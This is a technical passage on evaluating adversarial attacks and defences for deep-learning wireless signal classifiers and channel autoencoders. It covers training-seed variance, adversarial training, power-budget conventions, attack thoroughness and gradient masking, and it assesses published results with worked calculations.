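The two-signal example gives a reason to expect the training SNR to matter, but the best wireless experiment testing this had mixed results. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling*, Yi and El Gamal (2021) trained residual networks on RML2016.10b, once with all 20 SNR levels and once with only 0 and 18 dB. They kept 64, 32 or 16 of the 128 samples in each window and tried five ways of choosing them. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small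 perturbation that changes the predicted label, and capped the perturbation's power at the noise power.

Training on two SNR levels lowered accuracy under attack, averaged over the five ways of choosing samples, from 48.1% to 47.4% with 64 samples, from 44.7% to 41.6% with 32, and from 39.7% to 32.9% with 16. The change between individual pairs of networks ranged from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 9.3. Because only one network was trained per setting, it is unclear how much of that range comes from the SNR levels and how much from the training seed.

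For the network with 64 evenly spaced samples and all SNR levels, one table gives 34.9% under the white-box attack and another gives 51.0%. The second table probably averages over a different range of test SNRs, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

*The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019) trained classifiers at one SNR and tested them at others. It attributes the errors to decision boundaries that fit the training noise level.

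Adding noise to the training signals should also widen margins. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports a test of this at an SNR of 10 dB, with ten noisy copies of each training signal. Noise of σ = 0.001 or 0.005 raised accuracy at every attack power, while much stronger noise lowered it. Using more copies raised accuracy further but slowed training.

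A second team would first have to find out what σ means, because the paper calls it a variance although the symbol usually stands for a standard deviation. In unit-energy windows like those of RML2016.10a, the added noise would be 25 dB below the existing noise if 0.001 is the standard deviation, but 4.5 dB above it if 0.001 is the variance. If σ is the standard deviation, the improvement may have come from the extra training steps that the copies added. The team could check this by training on ten exact copies instead of noisy ones.

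Regularisation covers any change to training that discourages extreme solutions. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the right answer a probability of perhaps 0.9 instead of 1. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) combined it with added noise and a rule for rejecting suspicious inputs, using the dataset and network from Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack. The combination withstood the attack better than rejection alone or no defence, but the comparison does not show how much label smoothing and noise each contributed. Smoothing also changes the gradient the attacker relies on, so a one-step attack may succeed less often even if the network's decision boundary hasn't moved.

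The number of training epochs can also affect attack results. Once a network classifies nearly all training signals correctly, further training mainly makes it more confident. If the probability of the right label rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient becomes zero and a gradient attack can't find a direction, even if a small perturbation would cause an error. The decision boundary also keeps shifting, and the usual stopping rule, which keeps the weights with the best clean validation accuracy, doesn't measure how far signals are from that boundary. Two teams that stop at different epochs can therefore get networks with equal accuracy but different robustness. No wireless study seems to have varied the number of epochs alone.

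The same is true of input normalisation, apart from its effect on the PSR. In a unit-energy window of 128 IQ samples, a typical I or Q value is about 1/16. If a team multiplies all inputs by 16, the first layer can compute the same function with weights a sixteenth as large. If training penalises squared weights, the penalty on these weights is then 256 times smaller, so it does less to stop the network's output from changing sharply with small changes in the input.

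With inputs of 64, 32 and 16 evenly spaced samples, Yi and El Gamal's networks reached accuracies of 59.3%, 52.3% and 45.2% without an attack and 34.9%, 35.0% and 29.2% with one. The 7 points gained by using 64 samples instead of 32 disappeared under attack. Maroto and colleagues found that at a PSR of -20 dB, the accuracy of their VT-CNN2 variant fell from 58.6% to 32.5% on the 128-sample windows of RML2016.10a, and from 45.2% to 5.1% on the 1,024-sample windows of RadioML 2018.01A. The larger drop on the longer windows agrees with the estimate that a longer window gives the attacker a larger advantage, but the two datasets also differ in their classes, channels and SNR range.

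### How much a new seed changes

Changing the training seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, had little effect on clean accuracy in the one recent wireless measurement at hand. *Beyond Raw IQ* (2026) trained a modulation classifier with five seeds and reports an average accuracy of 49.22% on noisy but unattacked signals, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points.

For robust accuracy, no wireless study seems to report the spread over many retrained classifiers, and Sadeghi and Larsson's footnote about ten autoencoders mentions only a common trend. The evidence from other fields points both ways:

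| Study | Measure | Training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Raw IQ* | Modulation classification without an attack | 5 | 0.5 points |
| *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* | Certified robustness, not wireless | 10 | 28.8 points |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | Robust accuracy in image recognition after adversarial training | 5 | 0.15 points |
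| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | The same, for attacks that change few pixels | 3 | 0.2 to 0.7 points |

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports by far the largest spread, with a gap of 83 points in certified robustness between the best and the worst of ten seeds. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The program may fail to find a proof for a robust input, so some of the spread may come from missed proofs. In earlier work that the paper cites, 50 seeds of an image classifier had clean accuracies within 0.5 points of each other.

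The two studies with little spread, *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), trained their networks on attacked images. This may explain the difference, because adversarial training optimises margins directly, while the margins produced by ordinary training depend largely on chance. If so, using several seeds matters most in papers that attack ordinary, undefended radio networks.

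Yi and El Gamal also provide indirect evidence on whether a perturbation made for one training run works on another. What they call a white-box attack assumes knowledge of the sampling scheme, architecture and training data, but not of the weights. They computed the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same design. The fall in accuracy from 59.3% to 34.9% therefore shows the effect of perturbations transferred between networks, and an attacker with the actual weights could presumably do more damage. When the attacker guessed the sampling scheme wrongly, accuracy fell only to 52.1%.

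*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) similarly found that giving the substitute model a different architecture hardly changed the attack's success. According to the paper, attacks may transfer less well if the substitute was trained on signals from a different channel.

### A new constellation with every autoencoder

Chance affects a channel autoencoder more, because training sets the transmitted signals as well as the decision boundaries. The two-bit autoencoder can learn QPSK at any rotation with the same BLER. The sixteen signals of the 2019 letter's (7,4) autoencoder, each a list of 14 numbers, could also be rotated without changing the BLER, and the starting weights determine which of these equivalent versions training finds. Sadeghi and Larsson limit the average power of each of the 14 numbers separately, which rules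 out most rotations but still allows the numbers to be reordered and their signs changed in any combination, giving more than 10¹⁵ versions.

If two trained networks were related by a random rotation, a perturbation fitted to one would point in a random direction for the other. It would do about as much harm as jamming, so in 14 dimensions the attack would lose about 11.5 dB. Combining perturbations from many networks would not help, because the perturbations would have no direction in common.

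Ho and colleagues trained every autoencoder at 1 dB for 1,000 epochs. In the white-box setting, their evolutionary search usually beat the older gradient attacks. For a (7,4) system at a PSR of -2 dB and moderate E_b/N_0, it raised BLER to about 0.2, compared with 0.009 under Gaussian jamming.

For the black-box attack they trained several substitute autoencoders from independent starting weights and searched for perturbations against all of them in a single population. They then took the best perturbation for each substitute, extracted the direction these had most in common, and applied it to a target whose weights they had not used. The table gives the resulting BLER:

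| E_b/N_0 | 4 substitutes | 10 substitutes | 14 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.2876 | 0.3356 | 0.3364 |
| 7 dB | 0.0322 | 0.0578 | 0.0579 |
| 14 dB | 0.0005 | 0.0140 | 0.0140 |

Increasing the number of substitute networks from 4 to 10 raised BLER by 17% at 0 dB but 28-fold at 14 dB. Increasing it from 10 to 14 changed BLER by less than 0.001 everywhere. Two simpler methods of building the perturbation improved in the same pattern, so the gain comes from the additional networks, not the evolutionary search.

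With a single substitute, BLER at 14 dB was only 0.00006 or 0.00007, depending on the search. For a rough comparison, a Hamming (7,4) code with the best decoder would have a BLER of about 0.00006 under Gaussian noise at a PSR of -6 dB. If the experiment used that code size and PSR, a perturbation fitted to one autoencoder harmed another no more than jamming would, as expected from the rotation argument. But the result with ten substitutes contradicts the argument's assumption, because their common direction would be useless if independently trained autoencoders shared no structure. Ho and colleagues attribute the gain to shared adversarial directions but don't identify what in the constellations produces them.

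The substitutes added after the fourth may simply happen to resemble the target, in which case the number of substitutes matters less than which ones they are. To exclude this simpler explanation first, a second team could train 14 networks and draw several different sets of four and of ten. It could also use each network in turn as the target, with the other 13 as substitutes. Joint optimisation over 14 substitutes took 11 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, so these tests are practical.

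Ho and colleagues also transferred one perturbation from a fully connected autoencoder to four other designs, at an E_b/N_0 of 4 dB and a PSR of -6 dB. BLER rose from about 0.025 to between 0.074 and 0.080 for three fully connected variants, and from 0.024 to 0.087 for a convolutional one. The attack clearly still works when the architecture changes. It is less clear whether it is still more effective than jamming, because noise of that power would also roughly triple a BLER of 0.025 for the Hamming code. Measuring the BLER of the same networks under jamming would settle this.

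Their ten runs repeated the search on one trained autoencoder, so they don't measure how much results vary with retraining. The mean BLER was 0.242, with a 95% interval from 0.231 to 0.252, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.015 between searches. The winning perturbations had an average score of 0.68 during the search, because it favoured candidates whose scores were raised by chance noise. With fresh noise the average fell to 0.24, and a paper should report only this second figure. Ho and colleagues have released scripts for both of their attacks, which makes it easier to repeat these tests with new networks.

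### Adversarial training as a deliberate change

Everything so far changes robustness by accident. Adversarial training changes it on purpose, by making the network learn from attacked signals. *SafeAMC* writes the aim as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; *θ*) ],

where *θ* are the weights, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* a training signal and its label, and ‖δᵢ‖∞ the largest change to any single I or Q value. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is training against that attacker. In practice the program takes a training signal, runs seven steps of the iterated gradient attack against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked signal. Since the weights have now changed, the next pass needs a new attack.

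Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training of a modulation classifier took 14.68 hours on a graphics processor. Training the paper's own defence, a network that cleans the signal before classification, took 1.21 hours for the same number of epochs.

*SafeAMC* trained its two architectures on RadioML 2018.01A with and without attacks and tested them with a longer, 20-step attack. It states attack power as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, which the table converts to PSR:

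| Network | PSR in training | Clean accuracy | Tested at -25 dB | Tested at -20 dB | Tested at -15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | No attack | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | -20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | -15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Residual network | No attack | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Residual network | -20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
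| Residual network | -15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Robust accuracy rises considerably, but clean accuracy falls sharply. When trained at a PSR of -20 dB, the residual network loses 24.7 points of clean accuracy and ends up slightly below the simpler network, which it had led by 15.6 points. All these figures are averages over SNRs from -20 to +30 dB, so they include many windows that no classifier could recognise.

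More power in training also doesn't guarantee more robustness. It makes the VT-CNN2 variant more robust to all three test attacks but the residual network less robust to all three, even the -15 dB attack that matches its training. *SafeAMC* recommends tuning the training power like any other hyperparameter. With about 1.5 million test windows, sampling error is below 0.05 points, so even the half-point difference at -15 dB between these two sets of weights is too large to be sampling error, though training with a new seed might not reproduce it.

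Part of the drop in clean accuracy probably comes from the labels. *SafeAMC* notes that a perturbation at -20 dB can effectively turn 16-QAM into 64-QAM, yet training keeps the original label and so penalizes a reasonable answer. *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) therefore replaces the labels with the probabilities that an ideal classifier would assign, treating the perturbation as a little extra Gaussian noise. The min-max objective also contains no unattacked signals, which probably contributes to the drop. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with a weight that balances clean against attacked examples, and a paper that uses it has to report the weight.

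Results also depend on which attack is used for training. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) retrained classifiers on examples from each of four attacks and found that projected gradient descent, an iterated gradient attack, gave the best average accuracy. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, note that a classifier trained against the one-step attack often remains vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner attack. They train on several attacks so that the network can adapt to a new one from a few examples. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes the same weakness in adversarial training and instead uses a defence with a provable guarantee, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote.

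Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System*, found that adversarial training protected channel autoencoders against the white-box attack but considerably raised the block error rate (BLER) when there was no attack. Their alternative trains a second network to generate perturbations while the decoder learns to resist them. They report that this protects about as well without that increase.

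Dong and colleagues generated the perturbations "based on the MLP decoder" but did not say whether they did this separately for each newly trained system, which leaves some doubt about the protection. If they reused perturbations from the ordinary autoencoder, the defended systems may have done well partly because they had learned different constellations, which those perturbations were not designed for. Sadeghi and Larsson had already warned that an attacker can design new perturbations for an adversarially trained network. A team reproducing the defence should design new perturbations for each defended system, starting from the released code.

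*Where to Defend?* (2026), a study of networks that transmit the meaning of a text, presents such results well. It reports separately how much each defence lowers performance without an attack and how much it raises performance under one. It averages most results over two training seeds and checks the order of its main findings with a third seed.

### An invented example with ten networks

Suppose a team retrains a modulation classifier ten times and designs a new attack for each network. (The numbers that follow are invented.) The ten robust accuracies have a mean of 42% and a standard deviation *s* of 9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the mean is

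42 ± t · s/√n = 42 ± 2.262 × 9/√10 = 42 ± 6.4,

where 2.262 is the value of Student's *t* for ten runs. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), from another branch of security research, reports the same kind of interval over four training seeds.

If two papers each trained one network with this recipe, the difference between their results would have a standard deviation of √2 × 9, or 12.7 points. If one paper reported 48% and the other 36%, the gap would be less than one standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If the second paper had introduced a new defence or a supposedly stronger attack, readers couldn't tell from these two numbers whether the defence worked or the attack was stronger. Even a gap as large as the 20.6 points between the two networks of Maroto and colleagues would arise by chance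 about one time in ten if their recipes had this much spread.

Training more networks with each recipe would make the comparison more precise. With five networks per recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the two means falls to 5.7 points, and with ten it falls to 4.0. More test windows would not help, because they would only give a more precise measurement of each paper's own network.

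The spread also limits what a replication can refute. If the original paper reports a single network, the team should ask whether that figure could be an eleventh draw from the same distribution. The 95% range for such a draw is

42 ± 2.262 × 9 × √(1 + 1/10) = 42 ± 21.4,

so any published value between about 21% and 63% is compatible with the ten new networks. This is an uncomfortably weak test, and the only remedy is for the original authors to train more than once. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, as for clean accuracy in *Beyond Raw IQ*, the range would be ±1.2 points.

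### A procedure for retraining

1. **Start with the seed.** Train the published recipe five times and change nothing but the seed. Check the clean accuracy at each SNR before running any attack. If a run fails to train, exclude it by a rule fixed in advance, and count it in the report.

2. **Design a new attack for every network, then swap them.** Apply each network's perturbations to the other four as well. The result is a five-by-five table, with five white-box results on the diagonal and twenty transfer results elsewhere. Both directions are worth running, as in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022), where substitute and target exchange roles, because an attack may transfer better from one network to another than the other way round. For an autoencoder, this table shows whether the networks share a weakness or each has its own.

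3. **Let the spread decide how many seeds to add.** Five runs give only a rough standard deviation, and the true value can be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Ten runs narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. If the spread is under a point and the claimed effect is ten points, five runs are plenty. If the spread is 9 points, detecting a ten-point difference between two recipes four times out of five takes about 14 runs of each. With adversarial training at 15 hours a run, that is more than 400 hours of computing, and a team may have to settle for a more modest claim.

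4. **Separate training variation from test-set error.** Attack the same windows for every network, divide them at random into two halves, and compute each network's robust accuracy on both. Networks that do well on one half because of their weights also do well on the other, while luck with particular windows does not carry over. The covariance between the two halves, taken across the networks, therefore estimates the variance due to training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* made a related check with separate test sets and found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. It cites earlier work on clean accuracy with a correlation of only 3.1%, which means that the seeds that looked best there had mostly been lucky with the test set.

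5. **Measure the attack's own randomness.** Fix one network and repeat the attack with several random starts. If this spread is as large as the one between networks, the search needs more work before anyone compares training recipes.

6. **Then vary what the paper leaves out.** The training SNR is a good first choice, since it has a clear mechanism and at least some evidence. The number of epochs and the stopping rule come next, followed by regularisation, augmentation and normalisation. Change one setting at a time and use the same number of seeds for each. Leave the architecture until last, because a network with a different architecture tests a broader claim than the one in the paper.

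## Rerunning the attack: power budgets, attack strength and baselines

Once a team has several retrained networks, it can run the published attack on them. If the result differs from the published figure, the cause may be the networks or the way the team ran the attack. The team's power budget may have the same name as the original but allow a different amount of power, or its search may miss perturbations that the original search found.

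### What a power budget leaves open

A PSR depends on where the two powers are measured. Sadeghi and Larsson's 2019 letter defines it at the receiver, while Ho and colleagues fix a "transmit PSR" in their fading tests. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so if the attacker is twice as far from the receiver as the transmitter is, a transmit PSR of -6 dB becomes -12 dB at the receiver. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) divides the received signal power by the transmitted perturbation power.

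Their signal power also includes the noise already in each window, and their PNR is relative to a different noise, which they add to represent the channel between attacker and receiver. When this added noise was as strong as the signal and the perturbation was 5 dB weaker, a network that recognises Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals was right only about 20% of the time. But noise at that level lowers accuracy to about 70% on its own, so the attack accounts for only part of the loss.

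A "weak" perturbation also has two definitions. Sadeghi and Larsson's limit is a PNR of 0 dB. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler call a perturbation hidden if it is at least 10 dB below the signal, because a published detector can find interference above that level. The two limits are equal at an SNR of 10 dB. At 18 dB, the second allows a perturbation 8 dB stronger than the noise.

A budget can also limit the perturbation energy of each input or only the average over all inputs. Suppose half of 1,000 windows need a perturbation energy of 0.01 to change their label and the other half need 0.05. With a limit of 0.02 per window, the attacker changes the label of 500 windows. With an average limit of 0.02, the attacker has a total energy of 20. Using 5 on the easy windows leaves 15, which is enough for 300 of the hard ones, so the attacker changes the label of 800.

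The DeepFool attack steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary until the label changes, so it uses a different amount of power on each input. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that the same protocol classifier was 8.1% accurate under DeepFool and 12.8% accurate under a one-step attack, with both perturbations averaging 12.1 dB below the signal. Some of the gap may arise because DeepFool can use more power on some windows and less on others.

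A budget may limit the perturbation's total energy or the change to each I and Q value. If each value can change by at most ε, the one-step attack moves every value up or down by ε, following the sign of the gradient *g*. This raises the loss by approximately ε‖*g*‖₁, where ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A perturbation of the same energy that points along the gradient raises the loss by approximately ε√*d*‖*g*‖₂, where *d* is the number of values and ‖*g*‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, the sign-based attack raises the loss by about 80% as much, so it needs about 2 dB more power for the same effect. The gap is larger if a few samples dominate the gradient.

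### Two conversions

The 2019 letter limits the average power of each of the autoencoder's 14 transmitted numbers to 0.5, which allows a total signal energy of 7. Ho and colleagues limit the average total energy to 1. A PSR of -6 dB is a factor of 0.251, so if both systems use their full allowance, the perturbation energies are

0.251 × 7 = 1.76 and 0.251 × 1 = 0.25.

A team that copied the figure of 1.76 from the first set-up into the second would get a PSR of 10 log₁₀(1.76/1), or about +2.4 dB. The perturbation would be stronger than the signal, and the attack would look very effective. Copying the second set-up's figure into the first gives about -14.5 dB, at which the attack might seem not to work at all. The noise variance also has to change by the same factor of 7 between set-ups. Scaling the signal, noise and perturbation together doesn't affect the results, provided the decoder's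 input is scaled to match, but copying one without the others does. A team can check which scale a program actually uses by encoding all sixteen messages and averaging the squared lengths of the encoded signals.

The second conversion concerns *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, which trains its comparison network against perturbations of at most 0.16 in each I and Q value. An IQ sample has two such values, so the perturbation's power is at most 2 × 0.16² = 0.0512 per sample. If the IQ samples have unit power, meaning that I² + Q² averages 1, the PSR is at most -12.9 dB. The paper does not state the signal power, and other assumptions give very different results:

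| Assumed scale of the signal | Highest PSR for a bound of 0.16 |
|---|---|
| IQ samples of unit power | -12.9 dB |
| I and Q each of unit power | -15.9 dB |
| Constant-amplitude signal, with I and Q rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | -6.9 dB |
| Windows of 1,024 IQ samples scaled to unit energy | +17.2 dB |

The assumption in the last row is implausible, because no classifier could do well under so much interference. The third is plausible, because the paper's general definition of an attack keeps every perturbed value between 0 and 1, a convention from image recognition, where pixels are never negative. At the paper's SNR of 10 dB, the perturbation is about 3 dB below the noise under the first assumption and about 3 dB above it under the third.

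The same calculation reveals a discrepancy in RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West describe windows of unit energy, for which a bound of 0.002 would give a PSR of at most -29.9 dB. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler report that 0.002 corresponds to about -10 dB on this dataset. They also plot a window whose values stay within roughly ±0.01, whereas a typical value in a unit-energy window would be 0.06. Dividing each window by the sum of its magnitudes, instead of by the square root of its energy, would explain both observations. With that scaling, the same bound gives -8.8 dB for a signal of constant amplitude and -9.9 dB for one that resembles noise. A team that checks the file may therefore find an energy near 0.01 instead of 1.

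### How thorough the search was

A weak attack makes a network look robust. Every practical attack is a search, so the network's accuracy under it is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower that limit. At a PSR of -2 dB, Ho and colleagues' evolutionary search caused two to six times as many block errors as the gradient attacks they compared it with, including the 2019 attack.

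The most familiar setting is the number of steps, which a team can choose by plotting accuracy against it and stopping when the curve is flat. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual iterated attack, on VT-CNN2. Accuracy fell visibly from the first step to the second, and little after a few more. On their protocol data, the attack took about ten steps to reach its best result.

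An attack can produce a flat curve and still be weak if its step size is wrong. For their main PGD comparison on RML2016.10a, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler used 20 steps of size 0.01 with a bound of 0.001. The first step moves a perturbation value from zero to 0.01, and the attack clips it to 0.001. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step moves the value to -0.009, and the attack clips it to -0.001. After the first step, every value is at one of its two limits, so the attack never tests anything in between. The paper cites work by Croce and Hein on images, in which PGD became weaker once the step was twice the bound. Here the step was ten times the bound, so VT-CNN2 may be more fragile than it appears in these PGD curves.

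Restarting the attack from several random points within the budget reduces the chance that an unlucky start hides an error. An input counts as robust only if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding an existing error, a single run misses it 80% of the time, but ten independent runs all miss it only 11% of the time.

The choice of loss matters because the usual one, cross-entropy, depends on how confident the network is. Suppose the correct label's score leads every other score by 2, and somebody multiplies all the scores by 100. Every decision stays the same, and so does the distance to every decision boundary. But the lead is now 200, the probabilities of the wrong labels are too small for single-precision arithmetic, and the gradient is exactly zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this problem. It is

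-(z_y - max z_i) / (z_(1) - z_(3)),

where z_y is the correct label's score, the maximum runs over the other labels, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 cancels out.

Croce and Hein built these lessons into two automatic attacks in 2020. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB (which looks for the smallest successful perturbation) and Square (a random search that needs no gradients). An input counts as robust only if all four fail. This removes much of the guesswork about settings, but AutoAttack doesn't test any filter or detector that is part of the defence but missing from the program it is run on.

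Two attacks can give different results at the same SNR and PNR. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler ran an ordinary one-step attack on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, and accuracy stayed at about 40%. They contrast this with 0% accuracy in earlier work at the same ratios, which matches Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack, and attribute the difference to that attack's adjustable step length. But Sadeghi and Larsson also tried eleven directions instead of one, and their attacker knew the exact noise in the window. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler took windows labelled 18 dB and added more noise to represent the attacker's channel. A team would have to vary these factors one at a time to find out which one matters.

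### Gradient masking

Multiplying the scores by 100 is a trivial case of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and notes that defences relying on it often fail against other attacks, sometimes ones only slightly different from the original. Masking may also be accidental. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that masking is stronger in networks that store their weights as single bits, and that this can make them look more robust than ordinary networks.

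Several results should make a team suspicious:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them, at the same power.
- Random noise within the budget causes errors on inputs where the gradient attack found none.
- Accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, or levels off well above zero. An attacker whose bound is twice the largest I or Q value can turn any window into any other, so a working attack must eventually bring accuracy down to zero.

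None of these results proves masking, and masking can occur without them. An attack adapted to the defence, by someone who knows how the defence works, is a more reliable test. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) evaluates an image-recognition defence that contains a sign function, which sets some of the gradients to zero. The evaluation therefore joins the defence and the classifier into one program and attacks it in two ways. The first is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. The second runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the sign function with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

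A radio defence may also depend on something the attacker has to guess, such as the sampling scheme in the receivers that Yi and El Gamal studied. Any accuracy that survives only because the attacker guesses wrong depends on secrecy, and it disappears if the attacker learns the scheme.

### Early wireless defences

The 2021 letter *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* adapted its attack to the defence, although the search for perturbations was weak. The defence passes the last-layer outputs of VT-CNN2 to a support vector machine and rejects a signal if none of the resulting scores exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows the defence and computes the gradient through both classifiers. A perturbation succeeds only if it produces a wrong label with a score above the threshold.

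In the pseudo-code, the search takes one step of the full permitted length in each of eleven directions. Such a step can jump over a region where the receiver would be confidently wrong and land where it rejects the signal, which counts in the letter as a success for the defence. The support vector machine could also mask gradients. Its scores are sums of terms of the form exp(-γ‖ξ - ξᵢ‖²), where ξ stands for the signal's features and ξᵢ for those of a stored training example. Far from every stored example, these terms and the gradient all round to zero.

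Even this attack broke much of the defence. At a PNR of 0 dB, accuracy was 2% for QPSK, 6% for 8PSK and 7% for BPSK, but 61% for one of the analogue schemes. A better search could only lower these figures, so the low ones are good evidence of vulnerability, while the 61% is weaker evidence of robustness.

The letter's metric also counts a rejection as an error for an unattacked signal but as correct for an attacked one. The threshold rejects 10% of the clean windows that the system would otherwise classify correctly. A perturbation of almost no power would therefore raise the accuracy on all such windows from 90% to nearly 100%.

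Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler propose a two-stage defence. A first network estimates which of four perturbation strengths, including none, a signal contains, and then one of several classifiers, each adversarially trained for one strength, identifies the modulation. At a bound of 0.005, accuracy at high SNR was about 60%, compared with 10% for the undefended VT-CNN2. They claim in the abstract that the defence is an improvement even against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defender. But in the experiment they describe, the attacker steals the original, undefended network, so the 60% figure only supports a claim about perturbations designed for that network.

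An adapted attacker would compute gradients through the strength estimator and all the classifiers together, and could also choose an attack strength between those used in training. The defence already does much worse against an attack it wasn't trained on. When trained on one-step perturbations and tested with DeepFool, it improved accuracy by only 8% at SNRs above 0 dB.

The same paper reran two earlier defences and got worse results than originally reported. A denoising autoencoder, which tries to restore the clean signal before classification, kept about 50% accuracy at high SNR with a perturbation bound of 0.001, but only about 10% with larger bounds. According to Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, the original tests used small perturbations. A combination of six classifiers, three of which work on frequencies, also reached only about 50%. It was originally tested on four modulation schemes,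 but the rerun used eleven, including analogue ones that the frequency-based networks may handle badly. The reruns show that the original results depended on the perturbation budget and the dataset, not that they were wrong.

Defences that detect attacks need to be tested against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. *Conformal Shield* (2024) describes its attack as maximising the modulation classifier's loss, where the change to each value is bounded and the label must change. This formula has no term for the detector, so an attack that follows it is not optimised to evade detection. The detector in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* recognised the Carlini-Wagner attack less often than gradient-based ones, and small perturbations less often than large ones. This suggests that an adapted attacker would start with a small perturbation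 and a penalty in the loss for being detected.

### The 2026 denoising defence

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, a current paper, tries to clean signals before classification. It trains a network to recover clean signals from mixtures of those signals and Gaussian noise. In use, the network receives the possibly attacked window and a start time, which sets how clean the window is assumed to be. A start time of 1 means perfectly clean, and lower values make the network remove more. On unattacked signals, the accuracy of the whole system was 80.4% at a start time of 0.900, 70.0% at 0.850 and 37.7% at 0.700. The paper chooses 0.850.

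The tests use 24 modulation schemes from RadioML 2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. The table shows accuracy at a start time of 0.850 under the four attacks with comparable bounds. BIM is an iterative gradient attack much like PGD, and MIM adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients.

| Attack | Bound of 0.100 | Bound of 0.200 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| BIM | 40.3% | 35.4% |
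| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| MIM | 34.6% | 22.8% |

AutoAttack should normally be the strongest of the four attacks, but here it is the weakest. One reason may be that the paper ran it with 10 iterations instead of the standard 100. That gives APGD little time to adapt its step size, and if the limit also applied to Square, ten random trials would achieve almost nothing. The lowest accuracy in each column is the best available upper limit on robust accuracy. At a bound of 0.100 it is 34.6%, and the share of windows classified correctly under all four attacks could be lower.

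More importantly, the paper does not say whether the attacker computed gradients through the denoiser. Its definition of an attack mentions only the classifier, and several results look as if the perturbations were designed for the classifier alone and then passed through the denoiser. The paper attributes MIM's success to how well its perturbations transfer, which would matter little if the attacker had computed gradients through the whole system. Designing the perturbations for the classifier alone could also explain AutoAttack's poor result, because the best attack on one network need not be the best on another. Doubling the bound also lowered accuracy under PGD by only about 5 percentage points, even though it quadrupled the permitted power.

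At a start time of 0.700, BIM with a bound of 0.100 left a higher accuracy (40.0%) than no attack (37.7%). An effective attack on the whole system should not help the receiver. The excess may partly be chance. Nearly all accuracies under these four attacks are whole multiples of 1/3,000, which suggests 3,000 test windows and a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the unattacked figure seems to come from a different set. The explanation also doesn't fit well with AutoAttack being stronger than PGD at start times up to 0.800.

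The paper's most impressive results are against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, where accuracy was 60.1% and 61.3% at the strongest settings, compared with 30.2% and 32.1% for adversarial training. It gives the strength of these attacks as a number of steps or iterations and doesn't report perturbation power, so these figures aren't robust accuracies at any stated budget. The DeepFool setting also moves the signal only 0.01% further than the estimated distance to the decision boundary, so almost any later change to the signal could push it back across.

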